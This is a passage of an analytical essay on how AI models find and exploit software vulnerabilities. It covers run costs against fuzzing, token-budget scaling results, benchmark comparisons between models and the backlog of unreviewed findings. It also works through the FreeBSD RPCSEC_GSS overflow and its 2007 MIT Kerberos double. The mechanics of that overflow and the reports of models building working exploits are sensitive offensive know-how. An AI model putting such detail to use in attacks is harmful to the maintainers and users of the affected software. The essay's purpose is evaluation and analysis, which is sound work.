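Assuming a price of 5 cents per processor-hour, the $20 for one model run would buy 400 hours of fuzzing, and the budget for the OpenBSD search would buy 400,000. Google Project Zero's unsuccessful 150-hour fuzzing run on SQLite would have cost $7.50. VentureBeat wrote that the 500 or so flaws found by Claude Opus 4.6 had survived "millions of hours of fuzzing". Each million hours would cost $50,000, so a large fuzzing campaign can cost about as much as a model search.

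A fuzzer with the right driver can be much cheaper than a model. In the OpenBSD example with a 10-byte distance, about 1 in 390 million starting values triggered the crash. A driver that set up the connection and the single gap, then tried random values at 10,000 a second, would have needed about 11 hours on average, at a cost of about 55 cents. But to write that driver, a person would already have to suspect that piece of code, and the money spent on the model's runs went toward identifying it.

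Developers charge for models by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. According to Pesoli and colleagues, Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus 4.6 was $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, five times the price of its small model Haiku 4.5. The final bill is hard to predict from these prices, because models use different numbers of tokens and providers discount text that an agent sends repeatedly.

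In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured what searches for vulnerabilities actually cost. They gave agents ten tasks from CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws in open-source C and C++ projects. Each agent received the faulty code and the fuzz driver that passes input to it, but no description of the flaw, and had to produce an input that crashed the program. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ran in one harness, and the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran in three.

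| Harness and model | Tasks solved, of 10 | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 8 | $21.43 | $2.68 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | $8.58 | $0.86 |
| EnIGMA, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | $21.06 | $4.21 |
| Cybench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | $49.34 | $9.87 |

The open-weight model was cheaper than GPT-5.5 in one harness and more than twice as expensive in another. Lu and colleagues suspect that EnIGMA and Cybench made the agent repeat earlier analysis by discarding useful parts of its history. Each agent tried each task only once, so the difference between 8 and 10 solved tasks may be luck. Prices were also low because every task was certain to contain a flaw and the agent was given the point where input entered the program.

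The cost of exploiting a flaw is separate from the cost of finding it. Anthropic spent about $4,000 trying to exploit Firefox flaws with Opus 4.6, according to Pesoli and colleagues, or $2,000 for each of the two working exploits. Both worked only with some of the browser's defences removed. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic turned a known flaw in the Linux kernel into a working exploit for under $2,000, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*.

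### Longer runs

The formula for N runs assumes that each run has a fixed length, but a buyer can also pay for longer ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has studied how much this helps. Its tests are simulated attacks in which a model has to break into a prepared system or network, so they measure exploitation and planning more than the discovery of unknown flaws in source code.

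In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens per attempt, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

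AISI also looked at cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. This falls at first as the budget per run grows, because very short runs rarely finish anything. It then rises because the extra tokens go to runs that are already pursuing a wrong approach. It therefore makes sense to stop each run near the budget where cost per success is lowest and start a new one.

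Many short runs cannot always replace a long one. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with fewer than 30 million tokens, so thirty separate runs of one million tokens would all have stopped too early. Newer models also gained more from larger token budgets than older ones, so the benefit of extra tokens depends partly on the model's skill. Extra tokens helped most where an agent could check its own work, such as by running code, and helped little on a set of healthcare questions. A search for memory errors with a crash oracle is therefore a good use of extra tokens.

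AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* compared models' attacks on the same network, with the same limit of 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. Its performance was still improving when it reached the limit. This is evidence that Mythos Preview is more skilled at a fixed token limit, although no defenders were trying to stop the attack.

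### More skill or more spending?

When a single run has a small chance p of finding a bug, the chance that at least one of N runs finds it depends almost entirely on N times p. Running a model ten times as often therefore gives nearly the same result as using a model that is ten times as likely to succeed on each run. Readers can't tell from a bug count how much is due to skill and how much to spending unless the number of runs is also public, and it usually isn't.

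In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, and reports of software flaws surged. For *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counted high- and critical-severity CVEs, the standard public records of vulnerabilities, at 21 notable organisations. The counts were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Epoch AI pointed out that Glasswing also brought up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on them.

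At the OpenBSD rate of at most $833 per finding, $100 million would pay for at least 120,000 findings. A model with a tenth of the success rate at the same price would produce 12,000. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The comparison is rough, because the OpenBSD findings included less serious flaws and the partners have not published how much of the $100 million in credit they had used. Still, finding that many flaws does not by itself require an exceptional model.

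Firefox is a closer comparison, because the software stayed largely the same. Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, and Mythos Preview later found 271, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, according to Pesoli and colleagues. But the harness also changed. For the later search, Mozilla built one on top of its own fuzzing systems, with many parallel machines and automatic removal of duplicates. Neither search has a published total cost.

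In one Anthropic test, Carlini and colleagues gave both models the same number of runs, one on each of about 7,000 entry points in OSS-Fuzz projects. Opus 4.6 produced around 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest of five severity grades, and Mythos Preview produced 595, a little over twice as many. In Firefox, the difference was twelvefold. The two comparisons count different things, and a run may have cost more with the newer model. Even so, the gap between the two ratios suggests that Mozilla's harness and a larger budget contributed a good deal to the Firefox total.

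Results from the file-transfer tool curl support the same conclusion. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it before Mythos Preview searched it. The model found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four false positives, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in reporting fewer false positives and judging severity better. One heavily audited project can't settle the question, because a stronger model has little chance to do better where few flaws remain.

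Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, went further and called it "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. The test with equal numbers of runs is evidence against so strong a claim. But his complaint that Anthropic withholds the details needed to judge its totals is fair, and costs are a large part of what is missing.

Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with around 100 a month in 2025. About 95,000 CVEs had appeared in the same period, but only around 200 of them were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. These figures combine the work of many models, tools and people, so they are even weaker evidence of any one model's skill.

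### Most findings still await a human check

The table shows where the cost has moved in Anthropic's searches of open-source software. It compares the counts Help Net Security reported for 22 May with those on Anthropic's dashboard for 2 November. The dashboard covers all Claude models, so the growth figures are approximate.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
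| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Not reviewed by outside firms | 21,119 (92%) | 31,590 (83%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Over those 164 days, the models added about 91 candidates a day and the firms reviewed about 27. At that pace, the firms would need more than three years to review the November backlog alone. Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 reports without outside review, and the maintainers may have checked some of them. Even if they had checked every one, about three quarters of the candidates would still have had no outside check.

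At $50 to $500 per report, checking the whole backlog would cost between $1.6 million and $16 million. That is much less than $100 million in credits, which suggests that qualified reviewers are harder to find than money. The work may also take longer than Pesoli and colleagues assumed. Reviewers reproduce each flaw, judge its severity, look for an existing fix and write a report. Maintainers then repair the code. As of May, they took about two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

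Reports of real flaws can still waste effort. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix in its rate of valid findings. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals among the 7,349 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, or 28% of the total, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Severity ratings can also be a problem. Mythos Preview rated a flaw in Temporal Server as critical, but the maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential.

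In October, Anthropic began offering maintainers a free scanner that sends them reports no human has reviewed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes an early trial that produced 97 serious findings from 48 projects. Outside testers judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but already known, and one invalid. The scanner removes Anthropic's review bottleneck by leaving the checking to the maintainers, who have to opt in.

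The share of false reports can be much higher in well-tested code. By 6 November, curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had received 45 reports from Anthropic and analysed 34. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low severity. A higher false share is likely even if the model makes mistakes no more often there than elsewhere, because when few real flaws remain, p falls while the number of false reports per run stays the same. Each real find then comes with more reports that somebody has to read and reject.

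## The case for general coding and reasoning ability

Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is the best-known statement of the general-skill view. Carlini and colleagues called the model's security abilities a "downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", where autonomy means completing long tasks without help. They argued that the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities. The general-skill view is easier to defend for finding vulnerabilities than for exploiting them, because finding one is close to ordinary debugging.

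### From debugging to finding vulnerabilities

Finding a vulnerability can take the same steps as diagnosing an ordinary bug. Suppose an online shop's program crashes while calculating a customer's average order. A programmer traces the error to a division by the number of orders. The code evidently assumes that every customer has ordered something. Someone who has just signed up has not, so the programmer runs the program on a new account, and it crashes again. The programmer has followed data through code, stated an invariant, looked for a case that breaks it and tested that case. The search that found OpenBSD's SACK flaw followed the same steps and involved a similar invariant, since the kernel assumed that a list still had an entry.

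If that is right, training a model to fix bugs and write tests also trains it to find vulnerabilities, whether or not the developer intends this.

The comparison is weaker at the start of the job. A programmer usually begins with a crash, but someone looking for vulnerabilities begins with code that seems to work and has to decide which of thousands of assumptions to doubt. They also have to imagine inputs that no honest user would send, such as a video frame with 65,536 slices. Supporters of security training can reply that it teaches these habits. Ordinary programming involves some of them too, since reviewing a colleague's code and writing tests for odd inputs both start without a known failure.

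Small gains in general skill could have caused the sudden jump in security results because the tasks are long. Suppose a search succeeds only if 20 steps in a row go right. A model that gets each step right 85% of the time completes about 3.9% of its searches (0.85^20). At 90% per step, it completes 12%, about three times as many. If an exploit takes 60 steps, the same improvement multiplies the success rate by about 31, from 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 560.

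Anthropic's results roughly fit this pattern. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.6 built two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview built 181. That gain is far bigger than in any comparison of discovery. But real agents can notice a mistake and go back, so the arithmetic overstates how much errors compound. Security training could also raise the accuracy of each step, so the pattern doesn't favour either explanation.

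### One run at each of 7,000 entry points

The cleanest comparison in Anthropic's April 2026 report is its OSS-Fuzz test. Mythos Preview produced more than twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6 from the same number of runs. The test also included Sonnet 4.6 and covered about 1,000 projects, with one run at each entry point (a place where outside data enters a program). Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash from each run on a five-tier scale.

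Tier 1 is a basic crash, and tier 5 is a complete control-flow hijack, in which whoever supplies the input decides which instructions the program runs next. The report describes the tiers between them only as steps of increasing severity. Any crash caused by a memory error is evidence that the model found a flaw, so the lower tiers mostly measure discovery. Tier 5 requires much of the work of building an exploit.

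| Worst crash | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | about 250–275 | about 250–275 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 | a handful |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each of the two older models caused 150 to 175 crashes in tier 1 and about 100 in tier 2. The older models crashed just under 4% of the entry points, and Mythos Preview crashed nearly 9%. The ten hijacks were all on separate, fully patched targets.

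Chance can't explain a gap this large. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were equally able, their counts in the two lowest tiers would rarely differ by more than about 60, but they differ by at least 320. Some entry points belong to the same project, which makes chance differences larger, but not five times larger. Hijacks were rarer, but all ten came from Mythos Preview. That would happen about once in 1,000 such tests if each hijack were equally likely to come from either model.

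The comparison is evidence against the strongest form of the harness explanation, which predicts that a better model adds little once it can use the tools. Every model had the same targets and one run per target, so repeated attempts could not make up for a weak model. The advantage must therefore come mostly from the model.

Some of the difference may come from longer runs. With one run each, the models had the same number of attempts but not necessarily the same number of tokens, and a model that works longer before giving up will find more. Carlini and colleagues also counted crashes, and several entry points can lead to the same flaw, so the number of distinct vulnerabilities is probably lower for all three models.

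Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did about equally well, although Opus is Anthropic's more expensive line. They were also close on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can reproduce known flaws from a short description. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.6 reproduced 65% of the flaws, Opus 4.6 67% and Mythos Preview 83%. A small gain in general skill may therefore not visibly change how many flaws a model finds.

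Anthropic has since used a version of the OSS-Fuzz test on which models score much higher. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8 and 80% for the later Mythos 5. Mythos Preview's rate was 9% in April, so the set-up must have changed, and scores can be compared only within the same version.

Even a perfect test of this kind could show only that the ability comes from the model. Attributing it to general skill also requires checking whether a model's cyber scores rise along with its other scores.

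### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI publishes a general index that combines many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how it makes similar indices for single fields, including cybersecurity. The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. Take a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, both chosen for illustration. A model with a capability of 140 should score 12%, one at 150 should score 50% and one at 160 should score 88%. Epoch AI finds the value of C that best fits the scores a model actually got. A model can then have one value of C for cyber benchmarks and another for benchmarks in general.

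In June 2026 the cyber index covered about fifteen benchmarks. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months) and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Mythos Preview's 7-month lead in cybersecurity may reflect its general ability, which was also ahead of trend. Anthropic keeps its own version of the general index, based mostly on internal benchmarks. According to Anthropic's figures, quoted in a reader's comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*, the company's best models had gained about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line. That is a lead of about 5 months (5.8/13.6 of a year), well inside Epoch AI's interval for the cyber lead. We would expect the two leads to be similar if skill in cybersecurity came from general ability.

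The match is rough. Anthropic's general index and Epoch AI's cyber index use different benchmarks and trends, and Anthropic acknowledged that its estimate for Mythos Preview has large error bars because few of its benchmarks are hard enough to measure the model well. Anthropic's index may also include cyber tasks, which would make some of the agreement automatic.

The cyber index has three other limits for the purposes of this question:

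- **It mostly measures exploits.** Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from four sets of tests that require working attacks: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks and a set of flawed financial contracts. In ExploitBench, according to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, every model could reach or trigger the vulnerability it was given, and the models differed in what they could build from there. Epoch AI found no benchmark for discovery in source code that still had room at the top.
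- **It can't show long-run differences between fields.** Epoch AI scales the cyber index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. A sudden jump by one model is visible, but a steady tendency for security skill to grow faster than general skill is not.
- **The result depends on the version of the model.** An early version of Mythos Preview scored close to GPT-5.5, and only the version that Anthropic released to partners in April was far ahead. Epoch AI has no general score for the early version, so nobody outside Anthropic can check whether its general ability rose by a similar amount in between.

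Another AISI measure does allow a comparison of long-run trends. It estimates how long a human expert would take to do the hardest cyber tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in 2026 that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The figure for general software tasks was 4.2 months, based on results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. When AISI left out one model at a time, its cyber estimate ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, so the two rates are hard to tell apart.

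AISI's tasks require the model to exploit vulnerabilities as well as find them. Its estimate of the doubling time is also not very stable, since in November 2025 it had still put the figure at 8 months. Similar rates would also appear if developers had steadily added both coding and security tasks to their training.

### Do cyber scores follow general scores?

AI benchmarks tend to rank models in much the same order. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compared 15 benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the models identically and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same field and 0.68 for tests in different fields. A model that does well in mathematics therefore usually does well in coding, and it would be odd if security were completely separate.

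Epoch AI warned that correlations look stronger when a benchmark covers models from several years, because a 2026 model beats a 2023 model at almost everything. A harder test is whether the scores agree among models released at about the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models from the second half of 2026. In the table below, the Intelligence Index is a general score from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Terminal-Bench measures how well a model carries out tasks by typing commands, FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of very hard mathematics problems, and ExploitGym measures exploit building.

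| Model | Intelligence Index | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 57.9% | 97.6% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 37.3% | 83.0% | 30.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 55.8% | 87.8% | 30.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 44.5% | 90.2% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 52.6% | 73.2% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.7 | 19.1% | – | – |

Among the five models with an ExploitGym score, how closely that score tracks general ability depends on which test is used to measure it. The rank correlation is −0.2 with the Intelligence Index, 0.6 with Terminal-Bench and 0.7 with FrontierMath. Five models are too few to prove anything, since a random order would give a correlation of 0.7 or more about one time in nine. The harnesses may also affect the ExploitGym scores, because the benchmark's standard set-up runs each model in its developer's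 own harness.

GPT-6 Astra scores only 0.3 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Intelligence Index, but it did far better on FrontierCyber, a benchmark from the security testing company Irregular. The benchmark sets goals on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws, so a model may have to discover a new vulnerability, though in some challenges it can exploit a known one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra also found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had missed.

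Astra improved on general tests as well as in security, though anyone looking only at the Intelligence Index would conclude that just its security skills had improved. It gained 21 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and 15 on FrontierMath. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which first warned about the model in August 2026, reported significant advances in both cybersecurity and agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task by itself.

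This flexibility weakens the general-skill view, because if its supporters can choose the general test after seeing the cyber scores, they can nearly always find one that fits. A stricter version would name the skill in advance, and the obvious candidate is long, self-directed work with code. That skill might also explain part of Anthropic's lead. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models are better at software engineering than their general scores predict, and have been for most generations. However, Opus 5 beats Sol by 15 points on Terminal-Bench but trails it by 8 on ExploitGym.

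There is little evidence on Google's models. OpenAI's table has no cyber scores for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In Epoch AI's June 2026 data, the older Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks, while Mythos 5 scored 36.7%. A model can score zero by failing at either the first step or the last, so these results can't show how far security skill lags behind general skill.

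Memorised flaws can distort cyber scores too. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the vulnerabilities in ExploitBench, where it scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. OpenAI therefore built a new test for *Path to Astra* (2026) from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that had become public between June and August. On these, Astra scored 39% and Sol 5.5%. Both scores fell sharply, but Astra still led, so memory of old flaws cannot be its only advantage.

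OpenAI's specialised models offer a small test of how much security training adds. GPT-5.5-Cyber is a version of GPT-5.5 built for security work. According to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, it scored 85.6% on CyberGym, up from 81.8% for GPT-5.5, and 39.5% on ExploitGym, up from about 26%. The general model could already reproduce most of CyberGym's known flaws, and specialising helped far more with exploits. However, GPT-5.5's high CyberGym score left little room for improvement. Part of the gain may also come from the specialised model refusing fewer requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* states that the company trained the next such model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, partly for this purpose.

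### How much "not explicitly trained" covers

Anthropic has published little about Mythos Preview's training data. The system card released with the model lists public text from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. The public text certainly covers security, and the private and synthetic data could include almost anything.

Carlini and colleagues credit language models with "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs", alongside intelligence and thoroughness. This fits Anthropic's claim if the knowledge came from ordinary web text. But it also suggests that the ability depends on more than reasoning, and an equally intelligent model that had never read about security might do much worse.

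The word "explicitly" is also ambiguous. Developers commonly train coding models on tasks with an automatic check, such as repairing a program until its tests pass. Some of the bugs in real projects are vulnerabilities, and some tests check for memory errors. Anthropic could have included thousands of such tasks without regarding any of them as security training, though a critic could reasonably disagree. On the narrowest reading, the claim means only that no part of training had the stated goal of finding or exploiting vulnerabilities.

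Anthropic's explanation for the general jump has a similar gap. According to the system card, the company's general index rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as it had before, depending on where one divides the trend. Anthropic attributes the change to specific advances by its human researchers, which it has described to outside reviewers but not to the public. If those advances improved reasoning generally, they support the general-skill view. If they came from new kinds of practice task, whether they support it would depend heavily on which kinds.

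By contrast, Fast Company Middle East reported that GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) also describes better coding, reasoning and professional knowledge than in earlier models. The later GPT-5.5 was less far ahead on Epoch AI's index than Mythos Preview, which suggests that direct training is not enough to take the lead. However, the two models' intervals overlap, and it is unclear how much security training GPT-5.5 received. For the same reason, Astra's results can't be attributed simply to general skill.

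Anthropic also has an interest in the claim. An ability that emerged by itself is easier to defend in public than one the company created on purpose. The claim also supports Anthropic's warning that other developers' models will soon have the same skills, which it used to argue for Project Glasswing. The claim may still be true, and Anthropic's staff know what went into the model. But outsiders can't inspect the training data, so the claim is weaker evidence than the OSS-Fuzz counts. Later models whose developers left cyber tasks out of training offer a more direct test.

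## The case for security-specific training data

Models read a great deal about security during training, including advisories, patches and accounts by people who found flaws. Developers can also add security tasks on purpose. This material could produce the ability to find vulnerabilities by three routes:

- **Recall:** the model has seen a report of this exact flaw and repeats it.
- **Pattern recognition:** the model has seen many flaws of one kind, such as a copy into an array without a length check, and spots the same mistake in unfamiliar code.
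- **Procedure:** the model has trained on traces of searches and has learned how to work, including which file to open, how to test a suspicion and when to give up.

Models can learn to recall known vulnerabilities and recognize similar patterns from ordinary web text, because advisories and patches are public. But that text contains few complete records of how a vulnerability was found, since people publish their findings and seldom the hours of failed attempts that came first. A model that has learned a procedure for finding vulnerabilities therefore probably learned it from practice that a developer arranged. That practice need not have been about security, because ordinary debugging teaches much of the same routine.

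### What a zero-day rules out

Carlini and colleagues turned to zero-days to rule out the possibility that a model was recalling a known flaw. They reasoned that if nobody had reported a flaw, the training data could not contain a report of it, so "a model's discovery of a zero-day must be genuine". Recall was a reasonable concern, because when they asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known Linux flaws, it referred in a few cases to walkthroughs others had already published.

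The argument depends on what counts as the same flaw. Programmers copy code, so two programs can contain the same faulty function. If someone reports the flaw in only one, the other copy is still a zero-day, even though a model may have read a full description of the mistake and its fix. The argument also does not rule out pattern recognition or procedure, since both work on unreported flaws.

Anthropic's best-known exploit example, the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw, turned out to have a published double.

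### The same overflow in MIT Kerberos and FreeBSD

NFS is a system for sharing files over a network. Its clients can prove who they are with RPCSEC_GSS, an authentication method that typically relies on the login system Kerberos. Each request then carries a signature. To check it, the server rebuilds the start of the request in a temporary 128-byte array. It writes eight 4-byte fields, which leaves 96 bytes, and then copies in the credential, a block of data that the client sent.

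An earlier step rejects any credential longer than 400 bytes, but no step checks that the credential fits into the 96 bytes available in the array. A 400-byte credential therefore runs 304 bytes past the end. The copy happens before the signature check, so the sender doesn't need a valid login to cause the overflow.

FreeBSD (2026) announced this flaw as CVE-2026-4747. MIT (2007) had described the same mistake in its own Kerberos software as CVE-2007-3999.

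| | MIT Kerberos, CVE-2007-3999 | FreeBSD, CVE-2026-4747 |
|---|---|---|
| Function | svcauth_gss_validate | svc_rpc_gss_validate |
| Size of array | 128 bytes | 128 bytes |
| Array declared as | characters | 32-bit integers |
| Longest credential accepted | 400 bytes | 400 bytes |
| Finder | Tenable Network Security | Nicholas Carlini, using Claude |
| Report to maintainers | 20 July 2007 | 19 March 2026 |
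| Fix | 4 September 2007, corrected the next day | 26 March 2026 |

MIT's final fix adds the 32 bytes of fields to the length of the credential and rejects the request if the total is larger than the array. Even people who knew where the flaw was could get this sum wrong. MIT's first patch still allowed an overflow of 32 bytes, exactly the length of the eight fields, so it had apparently compared the credential alone with the full 128 bytes. Developers from the University of Michigan and Sun noticed the error. A week later, Zero Day Initiative's *Multiple Kerberos Implementations Authentication Context Stack Overflow Vulnerability* (2007) still gave 128 bytes as the length above which the problem occurs, when the real limit is 96.

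According to *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, Anthropic's record of the flaw, Carlini proposed a different repair in 2026. He suggested enlarging the array to 432 bytes, enough for the fields and the longest credential. A model reciting the 2007 patch would more likely have proposed a length check. But Carlini told FreeBSD he had written the email himself, so the idea may have been his rather than the model's.

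### How the old code reached FreeBSD

Both copies descend from code with a University of Michigan copyright notice from 2000, and both keep Michigan's revision numbers. FreeBSD's *svc_rpcsec_gss.c*, the kernel file with the flaw, derives from revision 1.27, dated January 2002. MIT's version derives from revision 1.28, dated October 2002, according to the header of *svc_auth_gss.c*, MIT's repaired file, which FreeBSD now also distributes. The common code therefore dates from January 2002 or earlier, and it almost certainly contained the flaw.

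FreeBSD adopted the code after MIT had fixed its copy. Doug Rabson, a FreeBSD developer, added it to a library for ordinary programs on 6 August 2008, eleven months after the MIT advisory. In his message, *Add an implementation of the RPCSEC_GSS authentication protocol for RPC*, he called the source "an old implementation from the University of Michigan". He added the code to the kernel on 3 November 2008. The revision he started from was more than five years older than MIT's fix.

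MIT's advisory would have given him little warning. It described the flaw as a bug in MIT's library, listed MIT's releases and other programs that used the library, and did not mention that Michigan's original might have the same problem. Another developer reviewed the first import, and Rabson (2008) wrote in *svn commit* that he had tested the kernel version extensively. Tests with normal traffic were unlikely to expose the flaw, because the kernel uses only the first 36 bytes of a credential and a legitimate client has no reason to send hundreds more.

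### Did Mythos Preview retrieve the answer?

*FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (flyingpenguin, 2026) argued that the model's training data contained the 2007 fix and that the discovery was "just retrieval". The post offers no direct evidence that the data contained the fix, but it probably did, since MIT's advisory had been public for more than 18 years. However, pure recall would have produced a report about MIT Kerberos. Finding the FreeBSD bug took pattern recognition, though with an unusually close match, because the model had to notice that a function with a different name, in a different system, had the same structure and lacked the check.

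Security researchers deliberately look for copies or close variants of known flaws, a practice called variant analysis. Google's Big Sleep found its SQLite flaw by starting from a recent code change, and Claude Opus 4.6 found the GhostScript flaw by following up an earlier fix. Carlini and colleagues accept that most people who find vulnerabilities reuse known kinds of flaw. Discoveries made this way are just as useful to maintainers, but they matter to the question of where the ability comes from, because a model trained on every advisory has an advantage that doesn't come from better reasoning.

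Anyone could have compared the two functions after 2008, but apparently nobody did for 17 years. Carlini was uneasy about how simple the flaw was, and wrote to FreeBSD that "this feels like something that would have been caught". But even an easily visible flaw can survive for a long time. Many people may have assumed that someone else had checked the function, which Carlini and colleagues regard as one of the main lessons of the case.

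The flaw is so simple that the model may not have needed the MIT advisory. A careful reader can find it by adding 32 to 400 and comparing the result with 128. Suppose a model that knew about the MIT flaw would catch this flaw in nine out of ten readings, and a model that didn't would catch it in eight. A successful find would then multiply the odds that the model knew about the MIT flaw by only 9/8. The critics have shown that memory could have helped, but the find is very weak evidence that it did.

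It is also possible, though unlikely, that the agent found the flaw by seeing a repaired version of the function. FreeBSD replaced one of its authentication libraries with MIT's version in August 2025, so its source tree probably contained the repaired function during the search. An agent with the whole tree could have compared MIT's copy with the flawed one. But Carlini and colleagues wrote that the model scanned hundreds of files in the FreeBSD kernel, and MIT's copy is outside the kernel directory. Anthropic's public record describes the flaw and the proposed fix but not the agent's steps, which would settle the matter.

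A simple experiment would help show whether a model understands the code or is recalling a pattern. Someone could enlarge the array in FreeBSD's function to 432 bytes, which makes the copy safe, and ask the model to review the result. If the model still reported an overflow, that would suggest it was relying on the resemblance to MIT's flaw instead of doing the arithmetic.

The model's memory of the MIT advisory could explain how it found the vulnerability but not how it wrote the whole exploit, which depended on details of FreeBSD. For example, the FreeBSD kernel's compiler settings add a protective check only to functions that contain arrays of characters. FreeBSD declared the array in the vulnerable function as integers, so the function had no such check. MIT's copy uses characters, and the 2007 advisory would not have revealed the difference. According to flyingpenguin, Carlini made the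 same distinction in an email, saying that Anthropic had meant the case to showcase the exploit and not the detection.

### Is there a similar double for the OpenBSD flaw?

No other known flaw shares both the code and the faulty line of OpenBSD's SACK flaw, though earlier SACK flaws resemble it to different degrees.

The OpenBSD flaw that Plevinsky and Vainshtein reported in 2019 is in the same part of the system as the 2026 flaw, but it requires a very long list of gaps, while the 2026 flaw requires a list that has just become empty.

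Linux had a more serious problem the same year, known as SACK panic. LWN, a Linux news site, explained that the kernel could overflow a counter when it combined blocks of unacknowledged data. The overflow set off an internal check that halts the kernel. Like the OpenBSD flaw, SACK panic lets a number exceed the range the code can handle and causes a crash, but it doesn't involve the OpenBSD flaw's missing check on the start of a block or its empty pointer.

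Dillon's 2018 fix in DragonFly BSD is much closer, since it corrected almost the same chain of errors. A model that had learned from that commit would still have needed to apply the idea to a different function in a different system. The OpenBSD find is therefore better evidence of skill beyond recall than the FreeBSD one, though a remembered pattern may have helped.

### Practice on security tasks

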